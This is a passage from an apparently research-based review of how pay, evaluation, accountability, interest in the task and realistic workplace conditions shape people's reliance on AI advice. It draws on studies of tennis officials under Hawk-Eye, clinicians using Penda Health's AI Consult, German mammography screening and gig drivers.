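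This score shows how much of the decision came from the operator and how much from the machine, but not who deserves blame. An operator who always obeys an alarm scores 0% even if she could easily have noticed that it was broken.

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), 30 pairs of engineering students worked on a simulated factory task. One student in each pair decided whether items were defective, with help from an alarm, while the other watched. Each pair tried two alarms, one about as good as the student at detecting defects and the other much better.

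| | Less accurate alarm | More accurate alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility if the user had made the best use of the alarm | 69% | 12% |
| Responsibility calculated from the user's behaviour | 81% | 49% |
| User's own rating of responsibility (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observer's rating of the user's responsibility (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Both students saw that the user contributed less with the better alarm, but the observers' ratings changed only about half as much as the users' own. When the machine did most of the work, observers attributed more responsibility to the user than the user claimed. They could therefore blame the user too much after an error or give too much credit after a success.

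The users relied on the better alarm less than they should have, but probably not because of the observers, since users had behaved almost identically in an earlier experiment without them. The observers were fellow students who watched silently, had no influence over the users' pay, and wouldn't ask about their decisions afterwards.

In a real workplace, the person watching may be the boss. At the Israeli dairy discussed earlier, managers held the operator in an imaginary incident fully responsible for following a false alert, even though trusting the alerts was his best policy. Douer and colleagues also asked the same five employees about two other incidents. In one, the operator followed a false alert but ruined 400 litres of milk instead of 2,000, and the managers held him partly responsible. They also thought his decision was more reasonable, because someone had filled the container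 several hours earlier, so it could well have been empty.

In the other incident, the operator doubted a correct alert, climbed up to check the container and delayed production by 15 minutes. Most of the employees approved, and the quality manager said she always preferred to check when in doubt. But three of the others still held the operator responsible for the cost of the delay. An operator who wanted his colleagues' approval would therefore have a reason to check more often than was worthwhile. The evidence is anecdotal, as Douer and colleagues acknowledge, and five people's opinions don't show what operators do.

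Larger studies of self-driving cars also find that people blame users for things they don't control. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants, who held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for a crash than the passengers of an ordinary taxi. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants blamed drivers for crashes that they couldn't reasonably have avoided. These studies measured blame after an accident, so they don't show whether the prospect of blame puts people off using the cars.

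### When the machine judges the person

Professional tennis offers evidence of how people respond when a machine can publicly expose their mistakes. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge an official's call. When a player did, Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball, showed on a large screen where the ball had landed. Officials still made their first call without seeing Hawk-Eye's result.

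Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' first calls in 109 men's singles matches where players could not challenge calls and 589 where they could. Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball's position in both sets, so the researchers could identify mistakes even when no player challenged the call.

Once players could challenge calls, officials wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often on balls that landed up to 20 mm out, and wrongly called "out" 4.1 points less often on balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line. The error rate among all balls within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 points, which could easily be due to chance.

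The officials may have been avoiding the more embarrassing mistake. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is over and the challenger wins it. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Within matches, officials also tended to avoid whichever kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed.

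Tournaments didn't adopt the system at random, and nearly all the matches without challenges came earlier. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that had matches both with and without challenges, they found a similar but smaller shift that was no longer statistically significant. The system also brought more publicity and a new way to correct errors, so the study can't isolate the effect of embarrassment.

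The same incentive could affect people who, unlike the officials, have advice to accept or reject. Suppose a hospital investigates every time a doctor overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong, but never when she follows wrong advice. She can avoid an investigation by following the AI, even when she has good reason to doubt it. If the hospital investigated only when she followed wrong advice, she would have a reason to overrule the AI too often.

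### What does the audience reward?

Almog's first paper includes a model of how the same evaluation can raise or lower reliance on the AI. A worker compares her confidence in her first answer with the AI's accuracy. If the evaluator cares only about accuracy, the worker should switch to the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right. If she also loses part of a point for each switch, she should switch only when the AI's advantage is larger. If the evaluator likes to see people use the AI, a smaller advantage is enough.

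Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time. The second row of the table uses the penalty from the returning workers' scores, and the third uses a made-up reward for AI use.

| The evaluator rewards | Effect of a switch on her score, in right answers | She switches if she is less sure than | If she is 60% sure | If she is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | 85% | Switches | Keeps her answer |
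| Accuracy and independence | −0.36 | 49% | Keeps her answer | Keeps her answer |
| Accuracy and conformity | +0.10 | 95% | Switches | Switches |

An evaluator who values independence leads the user to reject advice that would probably help, while one who values conformity leads her to accept advice that would probably make her answer worse. Both make her less accurate, even though all three evaluators reward accuracy.

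The model also predicts that a worker who wants to look independent will first give up the switches that help her least, which are those where she is already fairly sure of her own answer. But Almog's workers lost about as much accuracy as if they had given up switches at random. Perhaps they couldn't tell which switches mattered, because their confidence poorly predicted whether they were right.

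There is less evidence for conformity. Almog and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions by Albright, in which an algorithm's lenient recommendation affected judges' decisions even when the information about the defendant's risk stayed the same. One explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, since they could point to it if a released defendant committed a crime. The dairy operator's alert gave him no such protection, because his managers expected him to know better.

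People also change how they present themselves when they have only a general idea of what an evaluator wants. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, participants described themselves as more analytical when they expected an AI to assess them than when they expected a person to. If an employer announces a review without explaining its purpose, some staff may therefore use a system less, to show that they can think for themselves, while others may use it more because they believe the company wants them to.

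Telling workers that only accuracy matters may not be enough, since Almog told them that. The evaluator in his experiment saw how often workers switched, but not whether switching helped. An employer who knows the right answers could instead show evaluators how often each worker accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice. A worker who used the AI heavily and well would then have less reason to hide it.

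## What changes when users care about the task itself?

Bonuses and evaluation give people an outside reason to do well, but many AI users already have a reason of their own. A birdwatcher wants to know which bird she saw, even if nobody will pay her or judge her for getting it right. Her interest could make her examine a machine's answer more closely, but it could also make her ignore good advice because she would rather work out the answer herself. There is some indirect evidence for both effects.

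Interest also matters for interpreting the experiments on pay, because a reward may itself make a task less interesting.

### Can a reward make people lose interest?

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people need autonomy (a sense of choosing what they do), competence and connection to others. The theory's account of rewards concerns the first two needs. People should lose interest in a task if they feel that a reward is there to control them, and become more interested if they take it as a sign that they are good at the task. Many rewards both feel controlling and signal competence.

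In a typical experiment, some participants are paid to work on puzzles and others do them without pay. The researcher then leaves them alone for a while and records how long they keep playing with the puzzles when they could do something else. This measure is called free-choice behaviour.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies of this kind. The table shows the average effects in standard deviations, compared with people who got no reward.

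| What people received | Free-choice behaviour | Interest they reported |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| A reward for finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| A reward for doing the task well | −0.28 | No significant effect |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

These effects are fairly small. If we picked a person rewarded for doing well and an unrewarded person at random, there would be about a 58% chance that the rewarded person spent less free time on the task, compared with 50% if rewards made no difference. Rewards such as money also tended to reduce college students' interest less than children's, and most participants in trust experiments are adults.

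Other psychologists disagreed that rewards generally do harm. Cameron and Pierce concluded in 1994 that the negative effects were limited and easy to prevent. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, did a new meta-analysis and again found that rewards are not harmful in general. Rewards made people more likely to continue by choice with tasks they found dull. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, replied that Cameron had found no problems with their analysis, and that hers seemed to repeat the errors of her group's earlier ones.

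Part of the disagreement may come from which tasks the reviews average together. If rewards reduced interest in enjoyable tasks and increased it in dull ones by the same amount, a review that combined the two could find no effect. Deci and colleagues' theory is about tasks that people already find interesting, so the two sides' results for dull tasks don't necessarily conflict. People may have too little interest in sorting blurred photos for five minutes for a bonus to reduce it.

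Losing interest could still matter for the quality of people's decisions. In another meta-analysis, *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) found that intrinsic motivation better predicted how well people worked, while incentives better predicted how much they did. Catching a machine's mistakes depends mostly on how well people work. But people may also enjoy a task because they are good at it, so making someone more interested might not improve her work as much as this result suggests.

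### Why a trust experiment could miss the effect

Most trust experiments on pay compare a bonus with a fixed fee, so even the comparison group is paid. In the speed-dating study, for example, people who weren't offered a bonus still received a fee. If participants have to finish the task to get the fee, it counts as a reward for finishing, and such rewards reduced free-choice behaviour about as much as rewards for doing well. Both groups could therefore be less interested in the task than unpaid volunteers, and comparing the two groups wouldn't show this.

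Comparing paid participants with volunteers doesn't isolate the effect of pay, because different people sign up. *When Thinking Pays Off* cites Mao and colleagues, who found that volunteers and paid online workers differed in motivation and in the quality of their contributions. It also cites Patel and colleagues, who found that cash rewards changed who entered online contests. A better test would recruit people who expect no payment and then offer a random half of them a bonus.

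A reward usually encourages the behaviour it pays for while it lasts, and the loss of interest in the task appears after it ends. Trust experiments usually stop while the bonus still applies, so they would probably miss that loss.

Suppose a company's staff check 40% of an AI system's recommendations. The company introduces a bonus for catching errors, and the rate rises to 60%. When the bonus ends, there are three possibilities:

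- The rate returns to 40%, as behavioural psychologists before 1971 would have expected.
- It falls below 40%, because staff used to find the checking interesting and now see it as something they do for money.
- It stays above 40%, because the checking was dull and the bonus gave staff a reason to get into it.

The second outcome fits Deci and colleagues' findings, and the third fits Cameron and colleagues' findings on dull tasks. A company could find out which outcome occurs if it keeps recording how often staff check after the bonus ends.

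People normally ask an AI system a question because they want to know the answer, but participants in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting experiment were trying to win money. The questions were fictional, so there was nothing to learn from the answers. The researchers also warn that this change of goal affects how participants behave, citing the 1999 meta-analysis.

The warning is reasonable, but the meta-analysis only partly supports it, because it concerns whether people continue with a task after being rewarded, not whether they trust a machine while being paid. The betting experiment had no unpaid group, so it can't show how the money affected trust. A curious user might lose less trust after a wrong answer because she hasn't lost any money, or more if she believed the answer and repeated it to a friend.

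### Does being judged have the same effect?

Expecting to be evaluated may also make a task less interesting. Deci and colleagues describe experiments by Harackiewicz and colleagues that compared people in three situations:

| | Expected to be evaluated? | Praised? | Rewarded for doing well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | No |

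Group 1 was more interested in the task than Group 2, so the reward seems to have made up for some of the harm from being evaluated. But Group 1 was no more interested than Group 3, who heard the same praise without expecting to be evaluated.

Feedback that pressures people to keep doing well can also make them less interested in a task. In one experiment, people were less interested after hearing "Excellent, you should keep up the good work" than after learning only that their score was well above average. The word "should" was meant to add pressure. In another, people were less interested when the experimenter said he needed them to keep doing well so he could use their data.

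A manager who wants staff to keep checking an AI system might therefore do better to tell them how many errors they caught than to tell them that they should keep it up. This is an extrapolation, because neither experiment involved advice from a machine. The feedback studied was also praise, whereas feedback on AI-assisted decisions often tells people they were wrong. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, the paid group also got feedback after every answer, which could have made some participants more interested and discouraged others.

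### Enjoying the work or caring about the answer

Interest in a task can mean enjoying it or caring about getting it right. Self-determination theory uses "intrinsic motivation" mainly for enjoyment. The two often go together, but the acceptance rule implies that they can affect reliance in opposite ways.

In the earlier examples, solving the problem was a chore, so the user's effort counted as a drawback. If she enjoys solving it, that effort becomes a benefit.

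Suppose again that she is right 80% of the time when working alone and there is no penalty for a wrong answer. The table shows how accurate the AI has to be before she accepts its advice.

| | 6p for a right answer | 60p for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solving is a chore (costs her 1p) | 63% | 78% |
| She doesn't mind either way | 80% | 80% |
| She enjoys solving (worth 1p to her) | 97% | 82% |

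When a correct answer pays 6p, a user who enjoys the work can be better off rejecting advice from an AI that is right 90% of the time. Accepting the advice would earn her 5.4p per problem on average. Solving the problem herself, with 80% accuracy, earns her 4.8p on average plus enjoyment worth 1p, for a total of 5.8p. She therefore works alone and gets 80 of 100 problems right, when she could have got 90 by following the AI. This is under-reliance, but it may be a sensible choice for her.

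With a 60p bonus, she accepts the same AI's advice, because the enjoyment is no longer worth the lost money. Raising the bonus makes people who enjoy the task easier to persuade and people who find it a chore harder to persuade. An experiment with equal numbers of both could therefore find no average effect of pay, even though the bonus changed what many of them did.

Caring about the answer works like a larger reward. Suppose a user finds the work a chore and gets a bonus of only 6p for a correct answer, but would pay another 54p to be right. She then accepts the AI's advice only if the AI is right more than 78% of the time, the same threshold as if the bonus were 60p. She solves the problem herself when the AI is right 70% of the time and accepts its advice when it is right 90% of the time, so she avoids most over-reliance without giving up much good advice.

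The rule gives the user only two options, but she may also be able to check the advice. If she enjoys looking for flaws in the AI's answer, she could check everything and still follow the advice that turns out to be right. Her interest in the task should then help her more than if she prefers to start from scratch and never looks at the AI's reasoning.

### Do interested users check more?

Users who care about the task may check the system's advice more, and so reject more wrong advice while still accepting right advice. Or they may want to do the task themselves, and so reject more advice, whether right or wrong.

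Some support for the first comes from research on need for cognition, a personality trait reflecting how much someone tends to enjoy effortful thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that prompt people to think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by asking them to decide before they see it. These designs reduced over-reliance and helped people with a high need for cognition more.

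But need for cognition is not the same as interest in a particular task. Someone who loves difficult puzzles may be bored by expense claims, while a birdwatcher who spends hours identifying gulls may normally avoid hard thinking. The study also suggests that people who like thinking benefit more from a prompt to think, but this doesn't mean they would check more without one.

*When Thinking Pays Off* also cites work by Liang and colleagues, who found that the effect of pay on online workers' effort depended on how interesting the task was to them. This could help explain why some bonuses had little effect. For example, interested participants in the emissions experiment may already have been doing their best, although the researchers didn't compare them with the other participants.

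The baseball experiment by Arkes and colleagues provides evidence for the second prediction. The knowledgeable participants who neglected the rule probably also liked baseball more and may have enjoyed picking the winners themselves. But overconfidence alone can explain the result.

Neither line of evidence separates interest from ability or knowledge. To separate them, researchers could give people a short quiz on a dozen topics and ask how much they enjoy each one. For each person, the researchers would then find two topics with similar scores, one that she enjoys and one that bores her, and randomly assign her one of them. She would answer questions on that topic with advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong.

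| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Interested users check more | More often on the topic they enjoy | About equally on both topics |
| Interested users keep the task | More often on the topic they enjoy | More often on the topic they enjoy |

The experiment would have to record both kinds of rejection, since the two predictions differ only in the last column. To test the effect of caring about the answer, the researchers could also tell a random half of participants that a charity would use their answers. The charity would have to be real, so that participants don't work hard for a made-up cause.

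### Drivers who needed the money

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured motivation and trust among 51 gig drivers doing their real jobs. The drivers tried a tool that recommended when to work. Before using it, they rated how strongly they agreed that it was important to make "some minimum amount of money" when they drove.

The table shows the average change in each measure for each extra point of agreement on that question's five-point scale. The ranges are rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's estimates.

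| | Average change | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before using the tool (1 to 5) | +0.30 | +0.09 to +0.51 |
| Daily trust during use (1 to 5) | +0.05 | −0.19 to +0.28 |
| Chance of keeping up or increasing reliance the next day | +3 percentage points | −7 to +13 points |
| Trust after using the tool (1 to 5) | −0.13 | −0.39 to +0.13 |

Drivers who cared more about earning a minimum income trusted the tool more at the start, when they had seen its recommended schedule but not yet tried it. They may have hoped it would help them. Once they started work, they could compare its estimates with what they earned, and their need for money no longer clearly predicted their trust.

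Chen and colleagues conclude that the initial effect didn't last. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than the change from a significant to a non-significant result suggests. The range for daily trust includes effects almost as large as the initial one, so the link could have continued. The difference between the first and last rows is harder to attribute to chance, but only 33 drivers completed all seven days, and the researchers measured trust with different questions at each stage. If drivers who needed money and were disappointed by the tool dropped out, the final survey would have missed them.

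The question is also a poor measure of interest in the work. Someone who badly needs to earn $150 today may still dislike driving. In pilot interviews with four other drivers, one said she was motivated more by meeting people than by reaching an earnings goal. She could have given a low rating on this question and still cared a lot about her work.

The study therefore provides better evidence about real financial stakes than about intrinsic motivation. As with the pilots who felt accountable, the researchers measured the motive but didn't assign it, so drivers who needed the money may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their trust. The same survey asked drivers what they liked most about driving. Coding those answers for enjoyment of the work could give a first, rough test of whether interest predicts trust.

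### Can using AI reduce interest?

People's interest in a task may also change as they use a system. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that working with generative AI improved people's performance but lowered their intrinsic motivation on later tasks. *When Thinking Pays Off* cites this as a drawback that ordinary payment schemes don't account for.

Self-determination theory offers a possible explanation. If the AI does the skilled parts of a job, the user has less reason to feel competent and less say in how the work gets done. Another possibility is that work without AI seems slow and tedious by comparison, even to users who felt competent while using it.

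The finding may not apply to every decision aid. Generative AI can produce a whole draft, but the trip planner's system only recommends a route. She can still compare the options if she enjoys that. She would keep more of the interesting work if the system showed its recommendation after she entered her own choice, rather than immediately.

If interested users do check more, a system that makes work less interesting could gradually make its users less likely to catch its mistakes. If interested users mainly prefer to do the task themselves, the same loss of interest could make them more willing to accept good advice. To find out which happens, researchers could have people work with an AI for several weeks, regularly measure how interesting they find the task, and include some wrong recommendations throughout. They would also need a group that does the same work without AI for most of that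 time, because people can get bored with a task even without a machine's help.

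## Would realistic work change what trust studies find?

Realistic work would probably change the results of trust studies, but the evidence is indirect because researchers rarely give the same task to people in a laboratory and at work. Most participants in these studies do a short task for a stranger and never use the system again, whereas a nurse or a delivery driver has to deal with the consequences and will probably use the same system the next day.

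### How researchers use pay to imitate real stakes

*Incentive-Tuning*, by Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions that recruited people through online work platforms. Of these, 83 reported a basic payment and 52 reported a bonus. Thirty-six stated a purpose for their incentives, usually to make the experiment more like real life. Only 12 discussed how incentives affected the results. The search ended in November 2023, so the figures leave out later studies.

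Researchers usually didn't explain how they had chosen the amounts. To make these choices more deliberate, the review proposes five steps:

1. Decide what the incentive is for, such as fair pay, careful work or a sense of risk.
2. Set the basic pay, using the minimum wage, similar studies, the difficulty of the task and a pilot.
3. Design the bonus, including its size, the behaviour that earns it and how performance converts into money.
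4. Ask participants afterwards whether the pay seemed fair and motivated them.
5. Consider whether the incentive worked and how it might have affected the results.

Kaur and her colleagues apply these steps to the trip-planning experiment, which paid a bonus for every right answer. They considered paying the bonus only when people answered correctly and the AI was wrong, which would discourage people from following it blindly. They decided against this because the experiment was meant to measure how appropriately people relied on the AI, and the bonus would have encouraged that behaviour. They also point out that people did worse on the more complicated trips, perhaps because these were harder or because they took more effort for the same money.

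The framework covers only money, and nobody has yet tested whether following it improves a study. A well-designed bonus can only make participants want to be right; it can't recreate working conditions such as having patients, colleagues and other tasks waiting.

### A small change in the task can reverse the result

Trust ratings can depend on the task people are given, even when pay plays no part. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people pictures of 24 meals. In one experiment, 183 participants predicted whether the AI would classify each meal as high in fat. This is a proxy task, an artificial stand-in for the real one. In another, participants classified the meals themselves with the AI's help.

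The AI explained its answers for half of the meals by showing four similar meals, and for the other half by listing the ingredients it had recognised. The last three rows of the table cover the 65 people who saw these explanations while classifying meals.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when predicting the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when classifying meals (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
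| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted it more when it showed similar meals, while people who classified the meals themselves trusted it more when it listed ingredients. The people who classified meals also caught fewer of the AI's errors when it listed ingredients, so a designer who relied on their trust ratings would have chosen the worse explanation for catching errors.

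Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study its explanations, while people classifying a meal can ignore them. They didn't test this directly, and the two experiments used different participants and paid different flat fees. But they repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The researchers also asked 11 people to classify meals while thinking aloud. Eight preferred similar meals as explanations, like the people who had predicted the AI's answers. Thinking aloud may have made them examine the explanations more closely. If so, asking people to describe their reasoning can change the behaviour a researcher wants to observe, much as expecting an interview can.

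### Harm to other people

Unlike a participant who loses her own bonus, a doctor who makes a mistake can harm a patient. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey with 57 respondents, 75% expressed trust in AI for stable patients on a ward, compared with 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. Strong distrust rose from 2% to 12%.

In the virtual-reality experiment, by contrast, a higher ramp didn't reduce trust. But critically ill patients may also be harder to diagnose, so the clinicians may have expected the AI to make more mistakes as well as more serious ones.

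Users of the bird-identification app Merlin reasoned in this way when researchers interviewed 20 of them for *Humans, AI, and Context*. The researchers asked them whether they would recommend the app to a vet who was treating a sick bird and didn't recognise the species. Some thought it was worth a try, as long as someone checked the answer. Others expected it to fail, because sick birds are often young and hard to identify, and the app had probably learned from few photos of them.

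The interviewers also asked about a game show with money at stake. People's answers depended on whether they would have to identify a photo or a recording, and whether they would have only 30 seconds. Researchers can raise the stakes in a laboratory and keep everything else the same, which isolates the effect of the stakes. At work, several things often change at once, so the isolated effect may poorly predict what people do. But the clinicians and birdwatchers only described their attitudes or imagined a choice, and they might behave differently in practice.

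### Workload and false alarms

Experiments often include many problems for the machine to detect, because otherwise they would take too long. At work, problems may be rare, so most alarms can be false even if the machine is accurate.

Suppose an AI flags 90% of brain scans that show bleeding and 5% of those that don't.

| Out of 1,000 scans | Half show bleeding | 2% show bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 450 | 18 |
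| False alerts | 25 | 49 |
| Chance that an alert is right | 95% | 27% |

A radiologist who responds to nearly every alert in the experiment but often hesitates at work may be judging the alerts sensibly in both settings. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about a tool already in use, found that many respondents considered false alarms a major practical problem.

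Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, recorded how 119 radiologists in Germany responded to AI alerts. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again. The radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

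At least 9% of the alerts therefore pointed to a cancer. Under the alarm rule, accepting every alert would be better than ignoring them all if missing a cancer is at least ten times as bad as an unnecessary review. Radiologists can do better than either policy if they can tell which alerts are false, but this takes time. They spent a median of 99 seconds on mammograms the AI rated highly suspicious and 16 seconds on those it tagged as normal. A screening radiologist reads hundreds of images a week, and an experiment that gives participants plenty of time to read 20 cases wouldn't reproduce this pressure.

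### Colleagues and professional norms

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, used colleagues' influence to get clinicians to act on an AI's warnings. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, AI Consult, which checks a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no concerns, yellow for moderate ones and red for serious ones. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can then continue without changing anything.

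Penda randomly assigned about half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to use the system. It also ran the system for the rest but hid its alerts, so the researchers knew which ones those clinicians would have seen. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians.

At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. The clinicians were professionals treating real patients, and Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were generally good, yet clinicians who saw them often changed nothing. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians with access to the system, and told each of them their rate of unresolved alerts and which tenth of the group they fell into. The rate dropped to 20% in this group and stayed at 40% among those without access.

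In this second period, the group with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to independent doctors who reviewed the records. In the first month, the reductions were about 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance.

The ranking was a form of evaluation, but unlike the evaluation of freelancers on Upwork, it gave people credit for acting on the AI's advice. It may not have caused the improvement, though, because Penda also coached people and made the software faster. Random assignment determined only who got the system, but everyone who got it also got the coaching and ranking.

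The rate of unresolved alerts is also an imperfect measure of good care. A clinician could clear an alert by improving her notes without treating the patient differently, or by following bad advice. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits with an unresolved red alert about treatment, but also in 34% of visits that ended with green. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model powered the system, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

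Penda's development work showed other pressures that experiments usually leave out. One early design checked a visit only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Penda also relaxed the alerts about incomplete patient histories, because following them fully would have required clinicians to change how they took notes too much.

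Professional training can also affect what people want from a machine before they trust it. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney and pregnancy specialists rated their trust in an AI system at 5.18 out of 7 on average. Their trust could grow when they confirmed that the factors behind its predictions matched what they knew about the disease. Participants who sort blurred photos have no comparable knowledge to check an answer against.

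*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* notes that primary care providers in countries such as Kenya often make complex decisions without access to a senior clinician. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. An experiment that forbids outside help may be fairly realistic for a remote clinic and unrealistic for a large hospital.

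### Using a system day after day

Chen and colleagues tracked trust over repeated use in their study of gig drivers, discussed in the previous section. The 51 drivers worked in Los Angeles, New York, Chicago and Houston. The tool estimated what they could earn in each hour of the week and recommended the most profitable hours that they were available to work. They used it for seven days within a two-week period.

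Drivers earned $40 for completing all the surveys, and the researchers repeatedly told them they didn't have to follow the schedule. Their main stake was therefore their own income. If the tool scheduled them for a bad time, they could lose an evening's earnings.

On the first day, drivers who felt they had earned at least as much as the tool predicted rated their trust about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale than those who felt they had earned less. The estimates suggest this gap closed after four or five days, though some disappointed drivers may have left by then.

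At the same level of trust, drivers whose earnings met the prediction were about 21 percentage points more likely to keep up or increase their reliance the next day. Trust didn't clearly predict reliance once the researchers accounted for earnings.

The researchers randomly assigned each driver one of four versions of the tool. The table's last two columns are estimates for drivers who earned less than predicted, so the differences between versions matter more than the exact values.

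| How the tool presented earnings | Trust before use | Daily trust | Kept up or increased reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | 3.16 | 32% |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | 3.08 | 60% |
| Range from bad to good weeks | 4.18 | 3.52 | 50% |
| Range, with more cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 59% |

The plain range would have looked best in a study that ended after one session, because drivers trusted it most before using it. Over the following week, drivers trusted the cautiously worded version least, but they were much more likely to keep relying on it than on the weekly average.

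Dropout could partly explain this mismatch. When drivers stopped answering, Chen and colleagues counted them as relying less, but had no further trust ratings from them. If unhappy drivers quit, a version could keep a high average trust rating while losing users. Each version also had only about 13 drivers, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Repeated use can also change how often people need help. At Penda, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the system and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the system pointed them out. Counting only how often clinicians changed a decision after an alert would miss this benefit.

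### Freedom not to use the system

Most experiments show the machine's advice to every participant, but workers can often ignore a tool or stop using it. An earlier version of AI Consult gave feedback only when clinicians pressed a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that they also had to choose what kind of feedback they wanted. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used this version in only about 60% of visits. An experiment in which the advice appeared automatically would not capture the roughly 40% of visits in which clinicians didn't use the tool.

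In the German screening programme, radiologists could choose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram. Some used it for mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. One reason was that doctors discuss suspicious cases together, and their notes didn't display properly if they had used different programs. The AI software also lacked a useful zoom feature for part of the study. These radiologists were choosing the more convenient program, so their choices are weak evidence of how much they trusted the AI.

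People who choose to use a system may still check what it tells them. Most of the Merlin users thought the app was right at least nine times out of ten, and they generally trusted it. But they were more suspicious when it reported a rare species or one easily confused with others. Some compared their photo or recording with the app's reference examples, or asked more experienced birdwatchers. One never logged a bird based on the app's sound identification alone. Several beginners said they didn't know enough to judge whether an answer was right.

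A single trust rating would miss this checking, and an experiment that banned outside help would prevent much of it. The interviews also covered only active users, so they left out anyone who had lost trust in the app and deleted it. Studies of volunteers at work have the same problem.

Even in healthcare, there is more evidence about attitudes than about behaviour. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies and found that 28 reported higher trust, confidence or willingness to use AI, while 11 reported positive changes in what clinicians did. The difference may partly reflect what researchers chose to measure.

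### What laboratories can do better

Researchers can choose cases with known answers in a laboratory, but in a workplace they can't always establish whether people were right to follow or reject a machine's advice. When Eisemann and colleagues published their results, nobody knew how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts had pointed to a real cancer, and finding out would take two or three more years of follow-up. At Penda, two doctors independently reviewed nearly 1,400 of the same visits, and they agreed on whether the clinician had made an error only modestly more often than expected by chance.

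They can also assign conditions at random. The radiologists' habit of switching software meant that the mammograms they read with AI were more likely to be normal, so comparing them directly with the others would have been misleading. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this, which random assignment would have made unnecessary.

Finally, researchers in a laboratory can plant errors, so that everyone sees the same mistake at the same point. In a hospital, they can't give a doctor wrong advice about a real patient to see whether she notices, and natural errors may be too rare or too varied to compare.

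In *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky plan an experiment that uses this control. In it, 400 people would count objects in pictures with help from an AI that is right exactly two-thirds of the time. A right answer would earn 25 cents, and a wrong one would cost 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group, so following the AI would earn an average of 12.5, 8.3 or 4.2 cents per picture. The researchers would record separately whether people look at the AI's answer and whether they copy it, and would pay people for accurate estimates of how often it is right, which is more precise information than most workplaces could provide.

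Professionals can take part in controlled experiments too. In Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 nurses and 9 doctors each evaluated 21 written cases, and the researchers recorded their trust and whether they accepted the AI's advice. The participants could use their clinical training, but their answers didn't affect real patients.

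### Testing pay and evaluation at work

A better study would have professionals do their normal job but, as in a laboratory, use cases with known answers and plant errors in the automated system's output. Breast screening would suit such a study because it produces many similar cases, and researchers can find out years later which women had cancer.

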